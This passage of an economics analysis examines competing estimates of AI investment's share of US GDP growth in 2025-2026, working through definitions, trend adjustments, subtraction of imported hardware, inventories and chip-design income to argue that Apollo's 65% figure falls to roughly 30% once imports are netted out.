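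A small persistent error in that index would change the share noticeably. Suppose AI investment is 5% of the economy, the top of Wolfers's range, and the official indexes overstated its inflation by 1% in each of the three quarters. Its real contribution would then be about 0.15 point too low (5% × 1% × 3). Correcting the error would raise a share of 61% to about 64% if the goods were made in the United States. If they were imported and import prices contained the same error, the share would rise to about 68%, because the correction would also raise real imports and leave GDP unchanged.

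### How precise the share can be

The share is sensitive to small revisions because total growth over the three calendar quarters is only about 2 percentage points. An error of 0.1 point in AI investment's contribution changes the share by 4 or 5 percentage points, even though 0.1% of GDP is a small error for the national accounts. The share is less sensitive over a longer period, when total growth is larger. Adding 0.2 point to total growth of 2% lowers a 65% share to 59%, but adding it to growth of 4% lowers the share only to 62%.

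Using Slok's definition and period, the share can be estimated only as about three-fifths, with a reasonable range of 55% to 70%. That range allows for rounding, ordinary revisions and modest price errors, but not for disagreement about which spending to include. A drop from 65% to 60% would be too small to suggest that the boom is fading.

The claim that AI investment drove more than half of growth is safer. With cumulative growth at 2.24%, the share would fall below 50% only if AI investment contributed less than about 1.1 points. If the contribution stayed at 1.3 points, BEA would have to raise cumulative growth above 2.6%. That revision would have to be more than one and a half times the size of November's, with none of it coming from AI investment.

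## Why other estimates range from a third to nine tenths

Other economists using the same BEA tables as Slok estimate that AI investment accounted for between a third and 92% of US growth, and more than 100% in one weak quarter. They disagree much less about how many percentage points it added. The shares differ because economists count different kinds of spending over different periods, then divide by total growth, which varies widely from quarter to quarter.

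### Where the figures come from

The 92% figure covers the first half of 2025 and comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who posted it on X on September 27. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his finding that investment in information processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth, and that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% without it. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025), released that week, put growth at −0.6% in the first quarter and 3.8% in the second. Those average to an annual rate of about 1.6%, so 92% of that growth is about 1.5 percentage points.

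Other economists' estimates for the same six months were lower. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 paper by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, reports that the investment bank Evercore ISI put the share at 70% before subtracting imports. That is about 1.1 percentage points of growth, which is also J.P. Morgan's estimate.

The Bank of Italy paper also has a table for the same categories Furman used. Those categories added 7.6 percentage points to the growth of private fixed investment in the first quarter and 4.5 points in the second. Private fixed investment is about 17.5% of GDP, so they added roughly 1.3 and 0.8 points to GDP growth. The average is 1.1 points, or 67% of growth. Furman's 92% therefore looks too high even on his own definition. He may have divided by an earlier, lower growth figure, or subtracted real spending in chained dollars, which can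 exaggerate the role of computers.

People changed the label on Furman's figure as they repeated it. Lichtenberg's headline is about data centers, but neither of Furman's categories includes data center buildings. An article from the Richmond Fed attributes the 92% to "AI investments", though Furman's categories also include payroll software and photocopiers.

Two teams in the Federal Reserve System have made their own estimates. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the St. Louis Fed, counted hardware, software, R&D and data centers. It found that these categories contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026).

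The 0.97-point figure must be an average annual rate, judging by BEA's contributions data. Intellectual property products added 0.34, 0.78 and 0.31 point at annual rates in the three quarters, and computers added 0.48, 0.38 and 0.34 point, according to *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database. Together they averaged 0.88 point at an annual rate, but their cumulative contribution was only about 0.66 point. The 0.97 is also too large to be a net contribution. Growth averaged 2.5% on the data available in January 2026, so 0.97 point was about 39% of growth.

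*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve Board, 2026) counts software, computers, data centers and power facilities. It multiplies each category's share of GDP by four times its quarterly growth, then adds a small correction for compounding. This avoids the exaggeration that comes from annualizing a fast-growing category's growth before multiplying by its share.

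The main series subtracts net imports of computers and parts, but Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives AI investment's contribution to growth both before and after imports. In the fourth quarter of 2025, AI investment added 0.75 percentage points before imports and 0.14 after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 1.18 points before imports and 0.73 after. The economy grew 2.1% that quarter, so AI investment accounted for 56% of growth before imports and 35% after.

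Getting a share of 75% for the first quarter of 2026 requires counting more categories or using earlier data. In BEA's April table, all equipment and intellectual property products together added 1.58 points to growth of 2.0%, which is 79%. In May, BEA lowered growth for the quarter to 1.6%. A contribution of 1.2 points, almost exactly the Board economists' gross figure, is 75% of that.

*AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*, by the wealth management company Carson Group, estimates that IT equipment and software contributed 0.80 percentage points of the 2.2% growth in 2025, or 36%. Levine's Barron's article, *AI Investment Shines in a Sluggish Economy*, attributes all of the fourth quarter's 1.4% growth "and a little more" to AI investment.

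The "one third" reported in August 2026 comes from Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) traces it to a Wall Street Journal story published the same day. The consultancy Capital Economics also attributes about a third of US growth over the past year to AI. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, arrives at a third too and shows his calculation. He starts with 44% for computers and software, subtracts imports to get 36%, and then takes off a little more for spending unrelated to AI.

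The table gives contributions at annual rates so they can be compared. Knightley gives only shares, so the table converts them to percentage points by assuming growth of 2.1% over the year, which matches BEA's figures in August 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Categories counted | Imports | Points | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, from Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | All information processing equipment, software | Left in | about 1.5 | 92% |
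| Evercore ISI, from Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | AI-driven investment | Left in | about 1.1 | 70% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | Hardware, software, R&D, data centers | Left in | 0.97 | about 39% |
| Carson Group | 2025 | IT equipment, software | Left in | 0.80 | 36% |
| Levine | Q4 2025 | AI investment | Probably left in | about 1.5 | just over 100% |
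| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | Software, computers, data centers, power | Left in | 0.75 | 150% |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | The same | Left in | 1.18 | 56% |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | The same | Subtracted | 0.73 | 35% |
| Knightley, broad | Year to Q2 2026 | All information processing equipment, software, data centers | Left in | about 1.1 | 50% |
| Knightley, core | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software | Left in | about 0.9 | 44% |
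| Knightley, core | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software | Subtracted | about 0.8 | 36% |
| Oxford Economics, from PYMNTS | Mid-2026 | Not stated | Not stated | – | about a third |
| Capital Economics | Year to mid-2026 | Not stated | Not stated | – | about a third |
| Slok | First three quarters of 2026 | Software, computers, probably more | Left in | about 1.7 | 65% |

Among the estimates that don't subtract imports, the largest contribution to growth is a little over twice the smallest, but the largest share of growth is more than four times the smallest.

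### What the lists include and miss

Software is the biggest problem because it is the largest item on most of the lists. Carpinelli and colleagues put software investment at roughly three times computer investment. BEA's software category covers accounting packages, hospital records systems and video games as well as AI. Knightley assumes that AI explains most of the recent increase in spending on both software and computers, although the computer category also includes ordinary office machines.

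Furman's broader heading includes equipment other than computers, such as medical instruments and photocopiers, which can change the estimate a lot in a single quarter. In the Bank of Italy table, information processing equipment other than computers added 2.4 points to the growth of fixed investment in the first quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 point of GDP growth. In the second quarter it subtracted about 0.2 point. Including this equipment therefore made the boom look stronger in the first quarter and weaker in the second, for reasons that may have little to do with AI.

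Most lists leave out communications equipment as a separate item, though data centers use a lot of it. Soto and colleagues exclude it because the category also covers mobile phones and broadcasting gear. They do include power facilities, since data centers need a lot of electricity, but that category also includes wiring for factories and utilities unrelated to AI. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed way to identify AI investment in official statistics.

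Spending on data center buildings is easier to identify but adds little to GDP growth. Construction was running at about $41 billion a year in July 2025, or less than 0.2% of GDP (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), so even a 50% rise over a year would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to growth. Most of a data center's cost is in its computers.

Spending on model development is harder to classify. When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a new model, Carpinelli and colleagues say the cost counts as R&D if OpenAI records it that way. R&D is part of investment, but an estimate that counts only computers and software leaves it out. Adding all R&D, as Rubinton and Patro appear to have done, includes the training runs but also other research, such as the search for new drugs.

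Some AI spending isn't investment. A household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption. A carmaker's subscription for its staff is an intermediate input, something used up in making other products, and it reaches GDP only through the price of the cars. The investment-based estimates count neither subscription.

Company accounts don't solve the problem. About a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025 was servers and networking gear, and much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries. Soto and colleagues also point out that the big technology companies increasingly lease data centers from others, so their own capital spending may not include all of the buildout.

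A gross count of software and computers includes some spending that isn't on AI and misses some that is, but the overcount is probably larger. Software is a big category, businesses were already buying plenty of it before ChatGPT, and spending on the omitted buildings is small. R&D is the uncertain part, because nobody publishes how much of it goes into AI models.

### Growth from before the boom

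Businesses were buying more software and computers every year long before 2023. An estimate that counts all the growth in these categories therefore includes some that would probably have happened without the AI boom. The alternative is to count only growth above an earlier trend.

According to Carson Group's figures, IT equipment and software contributed 0.80 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2025, or 36% of the total. Between 2001 and 2024 they contributed an average of 0.27 points a year. Subtracting that average leaves 0.53 points, or 24% of 2025 growth.

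The trend can also be a growth rate. Real investment in IT equipment grew 28% in 2025, compared with 6% a year from 2010 to 2024. Software grew 14%, compared with 9%. The two together were 4.1% of GDP in 2024, and a contribution of 0.80 point implies that IT equipment was about 1.6% and software about 2.5%:

(1.6 × 28%) + (2.5 × 14%) ≈ 0.80 point

At the earlier growth rates, the same categories would have contributed:

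(1.6 × 6%) + (2.5 × 9%) ≈ 0.32 point

| Method | Trend (points) | Credited to the boom (points) | Share of 2.2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all growth | 0 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Subtract the average contribution, 2001–2024 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 24% |
| Subtract growth at the 2010–2024 rates | 0.32 | 0.48 | 22% |

The second trend is a little higher because the categories are now a larger part of the economy, so the same growth rate adds more to GDP. Subtracting either trend removes about a third or more of the contribution, mostly from software. At its old pace, software would have supplied nearly two-thirds of what it contributed in 2025, while IT equipment would have supplied only about a fifth, so the jump in equipment spending is much better evidence of an AI boom than the growth in software.

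The estimate also depends on which years are used as the trend. IT equipment and software contributed an average of 0.71 point during the internet boom of 1996–2000, so by that standard 2025 was only slightly above normal. Technology investment has therefore contributed about this much before, though few people would use a boom as the trend. The FRED Blog says that AI-related investment added more to growth in 2025 than IT did in the dot-com years. This fits Carson's numbers, in which the difference is less than 0.1 point.

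Soto and colleagues describe a method that extends the pre-2023 trend in computer investment and counts any investment above that trend as AI investment. They warn that other changes will increasingly distort the comparison. For instance, if businesses had cut back on ordinary computers after the pandemic, the old trend would be too high and the method would understate AI investment. It would also understate AI investment if companies paid for AI by dropping other software projects.

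Slok's estimate counts all growth in its categories, including the trend. The average contribution of 0.27 point at an annual rate is 0.2 point over three quarters. Subtracting that from his 1.3 points leaves 1.1, or 49% of the revised cumulative growth of 2.24%, down from 58%. His list is probably longer than Carson's, so its trend was probably higher. The claim that AI investment accounted for more than half of growth is fairly safe if all growth in the categories counts, but a close call if only growth above trend does.

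### When total growth is small

If AI investment contributes a points and everything else contributes b points, then

AI share = a ÷ (a + b)

The share therefore depends on b, which includes government spending, trade, inventories and everything else unrelated to AI. If b is zero, the share is 100%. If b is negative, the share is above 100%, and it grows without limit as total growth approaches zero.

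Intellectual property products, the group that includes software and R&D, contributed almost the same amount to GDP growth in the third and fourth quarters of 2025. But GDP grew at a 4.4% rate in the third quarter and 0.5% in the fourth (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), so their share of growth was much larger in the fourth.

| Quarter | GDP growth | Contribution of intellectual property | Share |
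|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% | 0.31 point | 7% |
| Q4 2025, on April 2026 data | 0.5% | 0.29 point | 58% |
| Q4 2025, with growth as revised in September 2026 | 0.2% | 0.29 point (assumed unchanged) | 145% |

The share of growth from software companies and laboratories rose from 7% to 58% in the fourth quarter because overall growth slowed, not because of anything they did. The federal government shut down in October and November, and Carson Group calculates that lower federal spending took 1.2 points off growth. Without that loss, growth would have been about 1.7% and the share 17%.

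Levine's estimate of AI's share for the same quarter also falls when he allows for the shutdown, from just over 100% of actual growth to nearly 60%. Both shares are consistent with AI contributing about 1.5 percentage points to growth of 1.4% before the adjustment and 2.6% after it.

AI investment's share of growth can fall while its contribution rises, so the share alone can wrongly suggest that the boom is fading. In the Board economists' series, AI investment's gross contribution rose from 0.75 point in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 1.18 points in the first quarter of 2026. Its share of growth fell from 150% to 56% because the rest of the economy went from shrinking to growing.

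Shares of investment growth have the same problem. Fortune (2025) quotes the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics as finding that private fixed investment was "rising only due to AI-related spending" while everything else fell. The Bank of Italy table also shows the rest of fixed investment falling, with information processing equipment and software accounting for 107%, 102% and 130% of the growth in fixed investment in the first three quarters of 2025. The share was highest in the third quarter, when their contribution was by far the smallest.

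Furman's half-year combines two very different quarters. In the first, his categories added about 1.3 points while GDP shrank by 0.6%, so their share of growth is negative and meaningless. In the second, they added about 0.8 point to growth of 3.8%, a share of 21%. BEA attributed the second quarter's growth mainly to falling imports and rising consumer spending. Averaging the two quarters gives a sensible-looking share only because the first quarter's fall in GDP offset much of the second quarter's growth.

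BEA has since revised its growth figures for both quarters. The chart in Brown shows 0.1% and 4.0%, or about 2.0% for the half-year. If the contributions haven't changed, Furman's 92% would fall to about 71% and Evercore's 70% to about 54%. The share for the first quarter alone would be around 1,300%.

The contribution in percentage points is therefore the better number to compare across periods. A share of growth is close to useless for a single weak quarter, though it is reasonably informative over a year or more of ordinary growth.

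### Disagreements about facts and choices of definition

Some of the differences between the estimates are factual and could be settled by better data or by rechecking the arithmetic. One example is the gap between Furman's 1.5 points and the 1.1 points implied by the Bank of Italy table, since both use the same categories and the same six months.

Levine's estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 is 1.5 points and the Board economists' is 0.75, partly because Levine used BEA's first estimate and BEA later cut its figure for software. The rest of the gap may come from different lists of what counts as AI investment. Revisions also explain why the same Board note has produced two different shares for the first quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the net contribution as 0.63 point of 1.6% growth, or 39%, while the later figures are 0.73 point of 2.1%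 growth, or 35%.

Economists also disagree about whether BEA measures the spending correctly. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 point to growth in 2025 on the official data, but would have added 0.6 point if BEA had measured IT equipment fully. Carpinelli and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the undercount, which is that statisticians may class some AI servers as intermediate inputs rather than investment. If Morningstar is right, official GDP growth was also too low, so AI's share of growth would rise from 18% to about 25% (0.6 ÷ 2.4). That would change the share more than including or excluding data center buildings does.

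Nobody has the data to determine how much software investment is for AI, so analysts have to assume a share. That assumption then looks like part of their definition of AI investment, although the share is a factual question too.

The other differences come from choices about whether "AI investment" should include R&D, whether to count all growth or only growth above a trend, and which quarters to cover. The right choices depend on what someone wants to know. A bank assessing its exposure to technology spending may want to count all of it, including the part that follows the old trend. Someone asking what changed after ChatGPT should subtract the trend.

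Most of the gap between Slok's 65% and Knightley's third comes from choices of this kind. The November revision lowers Slok's share to 58% if his 1.3 points are unchanged. Knightley's broad count gives 50%, mainly because it covers the year to the second quarter of 2026. That year includes the third quarter of 2025, when the economy grew fast and technology investment accounted for only a small part of the growth. Dropping data center buildings and equipment such as medical instruments and photocopiers lowers the share to 44%, and subtracting imports lowers it to 36%. Only the last step, from 36% to a third, depends on a guess about how much of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

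The three estimates of "a third" may not measure the same thing, so they don't necessarily confirm one another. Knightley's covers investment after subtracting imports. Capital Economics made its estimate for comparison with a Chinese figure that includes indirect effects. The Wall Street Journal story that reported the Oxford Economics figure lists rising share prices among the ways AI was driving growth, because they encourage wealthy households to spend more. If the Oxford figure includes that extra consumption, the investment part of it must be smaller than a third.

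## What remains after imports are subtracted

Subtracting imports cut Knightley's estimate of AI's share of growth by about a fifth, and Soto and colleagues' estimate of its contribution in the fourth quarter of 2025 by four-fifths. If Slok's 1.3 points shrank by a fifth, AI investment would still account for about half of growth, compared with about an eighth if they shrank by four-fifths.

### A server and a software package

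Suppose a US company buys a server for $100, and $90 of the price pays for imported content. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $90, so GDP rises by $10. That $10 is what people in the United States earned from the sale, such as the distributor's markup and the wages of the driver and the installer.

The company then spends another $100 on software that programmers in Ohio wrote. Investment again rises by $100, but imports don't change, so GDP rises by the full $100.

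| Purchase | Investment | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | +$100 | +$90 | +$10 |
| Software | +$100 | 0 | +$100 |
| Both | +$200 | +$90 | +$110 |

A gross estimate gives a dollar spent on servers the same weight as a dollar spent on software. If imports make up 90% of server spending and none of software spending, a net estimate gives software ten times the weight of servers, so the result depends heavily on the mix. A $100 budget with $60 for servers and $40 for software adds $46 to GDP, while one with $40 for servers and $60 for software adds $64.

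The 90% is a realistic average. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, find that about 90% of high-tech equipment comes from abroad, mostly from East Asia. They define the import share as

gross import share = imports of high-tech equipment ÷ business investment in high-tech equipment

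and also define a net version, which subtracts exports of the same equipment from the imports first. Either way the formula divides one national total by another, without tracing any machine. Equipment that goes into a warehouse or is sold abroad again still raises the gross share. So 90% is a reasonable guess for servers in general, but the true figure for servers that US companies install could be lower.

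Software has some foreign content too, because US companies pay programmers in other countries. But trade in computer services is small and roughly balanced. Knightley puts exports at about $22 billion a year and imports at about $19 billion, so treating software as domestic is a fair approximation.

### Chinn's "about equal contributions"

Menzie Chinn, an economist who co-writes Econbrowser, published a decomposition of third-quarter growth on November 27, 2026, two days after BEA's second estimate. He splits GDP growth into contributions from computer and software investment, from imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors, and from the rest of GDP. He concludes that "accounting-wise" there were "about equal contributions to GDP growth".

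By this he means that computer and software investment added roughly as much to growth as the imports subtracted, so their net contribution was roughly zero. He does not mean that AI and the rest of the economy each supplied half of growth.

Chinn doesn't annualize his contributions, so they are about a quarter the size of BEA's. In the advance data, computers and software added 1.2 or 1.3 points to annualized third-quarter growth, and BEA's revision to software prices probably raised that to about 1.5. Without annualizing, that is a little under 0.4 point, in a quarter when the economy grew 1.1%. If the imports subtracted a similar amount, nearly all of the growth came from the rest of GDP.

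He had found much the same pattern in the summer. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), he compared investment in information processing equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and called the result "a wash in an accounting sense", except in the second quarter.

That conflicts with the estimate from Soto and colleagues at the Board, who found a net contribution of 0.73 point for the first quarter of 2026. Part of the gap arises because they count data center buildings and power facilities as investment, but most of it probably comes from how they treat imports. Chinn subtracts all imports of computers and semiconductors. Soto and colleagues leave out semiconductors, subtract exports of computers and parts from the imports, and give this trade less than its full weight in GDP. Axios reports that they subtracted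 only 0.45 point.

There is a good case for including semiconductors in the imports subtracted. If a factory in Texas builds a server around a chip from Taiwan, ignoring the chip overstates how much of the server's value was produced in the US. But many imported chips go into cars and factory machines, which have nothing to do with computer investment.

Ignoring exports is harder to defend. Imagine that a $50 chip arrives from Taiwan, goes to Mexico for assembly, and comes back inside a $90 server, which a US company buys for $100. The chip has entered the country twice, so imports total $140. Exports are $50 and investment is $100:

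$100 + $50 − $140 = $10

Subtracting only the imports would give −$40, wrongly implying that buying the server shrank the economy. This route is probably common. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* identifies Mexico as a major source of AI-related imports and a growing destination for AI-related exports.

By Knightley's figures, US exports of technology products rose from $9 billion to $17 billion a month over two years, while the deficit in these products rose from about $20 billion to a little over $40 billion. Imports must therefore have risen from about $29 billion to $60 billion. (Knightley says they tripled, but his deficit figures imply that they only doubled.) Imports rose by $31 billion and net imports by $23 billion, so using imports alone overstates the increase in net imports by about a third. Some of the exports are goods that Americans made from scratch, which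 shouldn't offset imports for US data centers, so the true error is smaller.

Chinn's result is best read as a lower limit on the net contribution of computers and software, and he doesn't present it as a measure of AI's full effect. In the November post, he notes that the short-run effect on the economy depends on how much further activity the spending generates. He adds that building data centers and power stations, which his categories leave out, might generate more than the equipment does.

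### How much imports subtracted in 2026

BEA publishes the contribution of imports to each quarter's growth. The first-quarter figures are from BEA's *2026Q1 (Advance Estimate) Comparisons* (2026). For the second and third quarters, TrendForce's *United States* (2026) reproduces BEA's series as of late October, and a companion TrendForce page gives the figures for goods alone. The services column for those two quarters is total imports minus goods. All figures are in percentage points at annual rates.

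| Quarter of 2026 | All imports | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (April data) | −2.62 | −2.43 | −0.19 |
| Second (October data) | −1.51 | −1.51 | 0.00 |
| Third (October data) | −2.64 | −2.77 | +0.13 |

The first-quarter figure of −2.59, which FRED still showed in May, is out of date. In June, BEA raised its estimate of growth for the quarter by 0.5 point, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of imports. This suggests that imports subtracted about 2.1 points that quarter. The subtractions for the three quarters then add up to 6.2 or 6.3 points at annual rates, or about 1.6 points of cumulative growth.

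Imports of all kinds subtracted 1.6 percentage points from growth, more than the 1.3 points added by the AI investment Slok counted. If AI-related goods made up about four-fifths of that subtraction, AI investment's net contribution would be zero.

That is high but not absurd. The Minneapolis Fed page describes how Michael Waugh, an adviser at the bank, used a large language model to sort more than 18,000 traded products into AI-related and other goods. He finds that AI-related imports have more than doubled since 2023, while other imports have stayed flat or fallen slightly. Axios reports that AI-related goods rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025. On those numbers, AI-related goods account for practically all the growth in US imports over the period.

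But computer hardware makes up only about half of Waugh's list. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems, which hospitals and factories need as well as data centers, and customs records don't show where a transformer ends up. The computer trade that Soto and colleagues subtract was about a fifth of the total import subtraction in the first quarter (0.45 ÷ 2.1). In the third quarter, if Chinn's two contributions were equal, imports of computers and semiconductors made up more than half of the total (1.5 ÷ 2.6).

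Total imports would have been useless for this purpose in 2025. FRED lists their contribution to GDP growth as −4.70 points in the first quarter and +5.03 in the second, because companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs and then cut back. The 2026 figures are steadier, though Baker reports that the inflation-adjusted trade deficit reached an annual rate of $1,320 billion in the third quarter, just below the record of $1,353 billion from the tariff rush.

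### A net version of Apollo's 1.3 points

Apollo's note gives no breakdown of the 1.3 points, so any estimate net of imports requires an import share from another source. The table applies several import shares to the 1.3 points and uses cumulative growth of 2.02%, the figure available to Slok.

| Assumption about imports | Part of the 1.3 points that remains | Net contribution | Share of growth |
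|---|---|---|---|
| AI goods are half of the total import subtraction | 40% | 0.5 point | 26% |
| Soto and colleagues' ratio for Q4 2025 and Q1 2026 combined | 45% | 0.6 point | 29% |
| Hardware is 60% of AI investment and 90% imported | 46% | 0.6 point | 30% |
| Soto and colleagues' ratio for Q1 2026 | 62% | 0.8 point | 40% |
| Knightley's ratio for the year to Q2 2026 | 82% | 1.1 points | 53% |

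The 60% share for hardware is a guess. IT equipment accounted for a little over half of the combined contribution of equipment and software in 2025, and about three-quarters in the third quarter of 2026, but Slok's list probably includes other categories too. The net contribution is 0.7 point if hardware's share is 50%, and 0.4 point if it is 75%.

Knightley's ratio is the outlier, for two likely reasons. His year includes the second half of 2025, when total imports fell slightly. He also adjusts imports for inflation using producer prices for electronic components, which have soared, so his real imports grow much less than their dollar value. If BEA's price indexes for computer investment rose more slowly than the index he uses for imports, his method subtracts too little, even though the share of foreign-made machines is the same.

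A reasonable estimate of AI investment's contribution after subtracting imports is therefore about 0.6 percentage points, or 30% of growth, compared with Apollo's 65%. Anything from 0.3 to 0.9 points is plausible. The November revision probably changes the share little. It raised total growth, which lowers the share, but it also raised software investment, almost none of which is subtracted as imports.

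Software and other domestic spending make up nearly seven-eighths of the 0.6 point. In the row that uses a 90% import share, they contribute 0.52 point both before and after imports are subtracted, while hardware's contribution falls from 0.78 point to 0.08. Servers are the part of the buildout most clearly connected to AI, but subtracting imports removes almost all of their contribution and leaves mainly software.

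Subtracting the earlier trend as well lowers the net figure from 0.6 point to about 0.25, or an eighth of growth, if the trend makes up the same share of software and hardware growth as it did in 2025. This calculation is rough because it treats everything other than hardware as software, but it shows how far the 65% estimate can fall without any change in BEA's data.

Goldman Sachs also reported a low net figure for 2025, which Gizmodo summarized in the headline *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. The Board economists' estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is also close to zero, at 0.14 point, but their estimate for the next quarter is 0.73 point, so "basically zero" doesn't describe the whole boom.

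### Imports that never become investment

All of these calculations assume that the imports they subtract went into the investment they count, in the same quarter. Often they didn't.

Inventories cause the largest single-quarter errors. In the example below, a distributor imports the $90 server in the spring and stores it, then a company buys it for $100 and installs it in the summer.

| | Spring | Summer | Both quarters |
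|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed investment | 0 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Inventories | +$90 | −$90 | 0 |
| Imports | +$90 | 0 | +$90 |
| GDP | 0 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Fixed investment minus imports | −$90 | +$100 | +$10 |

GDP is correct in every column, but the net estimate in the last row is badly wrong in each quarter and correct only over the two combined. This is one reason to distrust the Board economists' swing from 0.14 to 0.73 percentage points between consecutive quarters, and to prefer an average over several quarters.

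Inventories also affect Chinn's result. They supplied about half of the growth that Wolfers attributed to investment in the third quarter, or roughly 1.6 points at an annual rate. TrendForce attributes the quarter's jump in goods imports to AI infrastructure and to companies building up inventory early. If much of that inventory was imported hardware, Chinn subtracted machines that no company had yet installed, and the net contribution of the installed machines was above zero. The error will reverse when the machines leave the warehouse, unless new imports keep replacing them. October's trade data point to more imports. Chinn reports that the goods deficit widened from $135.1 billion to $149.5 billion in a month and that imports of capital goods rose.

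Companies can also buy equipment in one quarter and install it in another. BEA's method hides some of this gap because, according to its technical notes for the first quarter, it estimated the rise in computer investment from import data. BEA can therefore record investment in the quarter when servers arrive at the port, even if they aren't installed until the next one. This is partly why investment and imports match closely in the published figures.

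If customs data overstate server imports by $10 billion and BEA adds the same $10 billion to investment, the gross contribution is too high but the net contribution is right, because the two errors cancel. Errors in the software figure don't cancel this way. BEA based its first estimate of software investment for that quarter on what it calls "a judgmental trend", which is a weak basis for the largest category in the net total.

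Household purchases cause a smaller error. When a family buys an imported laptop, consumption and imports rise but investment doesn't. Subtracting all computer imports from business investment therefore understates AI's contribution. Imported chips in game consoles have the same effect. Subtracting only computers and chips, however, overstates AI's contribution by leaving out the imported transformers and cooling systems inside data center buildings. That omission matters for Slok's figure if his list includes the buildings.

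The errors from households and exports make the net contribution look too small, and the missing electrical equipment makes it look too large. Nobody has the data to say which effect is bigger. Inventory errors mostly cancel across quarters, so they matter less for a three-quarter total than for any one quarter, except for goods still in warehouses at the end of September.

### Chips designed in the United States and made abroad

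US companies design most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. Suppose the $90 of imported content in the server includes a chip priced at $50. The factory charges $10 to make it, and the other $40 goes to the company that designed it. Whether that $40 belongs in US GDP depends on which part of the company earns it.

| Who earns the $40 | Investment | Exports | Imports | GDP |
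|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's foreign subsidiary | +$100 | 0 | +$90 | +$10 |
| The US parent, which buys the chip in Taiwan and resells it there | +$100 | +$40 | +$90 | +$50 |

In the second row, the chip doesn't enter the United States until it is inside the server. National accountants call this kind of trade merchanting, and they count the $40 margin as a US export. A fee that a foreign manufacturer pays to use a US design is also an export of services. In the first row, the profit may still reach American shareholders, but as income from abroad, which GDP excludes.

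Companies often decide for tax reasons which subsidiary owns a design, so the same engineers in California can add a lot to GDP or very little. An estimate that subtracts computer imports from computer investment gives $10 in both rows, because the $40 export is recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Fiori and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which the United States imports capital-intensive goods for AI and exports knowledge-intensive services.

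This could raise the net counterpart to Slok's 1.3 points from 0.6 to 0.9, or 45% of growth, if half the price of the hardware stayed in the United States instead of a tenth. Half is a generous assumption, since servers also contain memory from South Korea and many parts that weren't designed by American companies. The calculation should also include only the design income from servers installed in the United States. When a US company earns $40 on a chip for a data center in Norway, US GDP rises, but not because of US AI investment.

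### Demand and production

Slok could reply that he meant to measure spending, and that spending on a server is $100 wherever the parts come from. He would be right about spending. The buyer has to raise the full amount, and an imported server uses as much American electricity as a domestic one. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* (2026) similarly argues that GDP made the economy look weaker than it was in the second quarter. At the time, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate put GDP growth at 1.4%, with net exports subtracting 1.3 points. Final sales to private domestic purchasers, which are consumer spending plus private fixed investment, including imported goods, were growing at 2.9%.

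The gap persisted in the third quarter, when final sales to private domestic purchasers grew at 5.8% and GDP at 4.3%, according to BEA's second estimate. Final sales are the better measure of the strength of spending by American households and businesses, and for that purpose AI investment should be counted without subtracting imports.

The 65% estimate treats imports inconsistently. It divides growth in AI investment, a part of demand that includes imported servers, by growth in production, which excludes imports. Including imports in both figures, or excluding them from both, gives a lower share.

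AI investment's share of demand growth should be measured against growth in final sales to private domestic purchasers. In data close to what Slok had, these sales grew at annual rates of 1.7%, 4.6% and 4.9% in the three quarters. They are about 85% of GDP, so they contributed about 2.4 points to cumulative growth before imports are subtracted. AI investment contributed 1.3 points, or about 55% of that. The share may be a little lower, because the 1.7% is a figure from the summer and BEA has since raised its estimate of first-quarter GDP. For production, AI investment's contribution after subtracting imports is 0.6 point, or about 30% of GDP growth.

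The 55% figure suits a bank that wants to know how much of the growth in private spending depends on AI budgets. The 30% figure, which measures how much of the growth in American output came from supplying the buildout, is more useful to a state government, because the state can tax installers' wages but not those of factory workers in Taiwan.

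## What the economy would look like without the buildout

The 30% figure is still bookkeeping, because it assumes that nothing else in the economy would have changed without the buildout.

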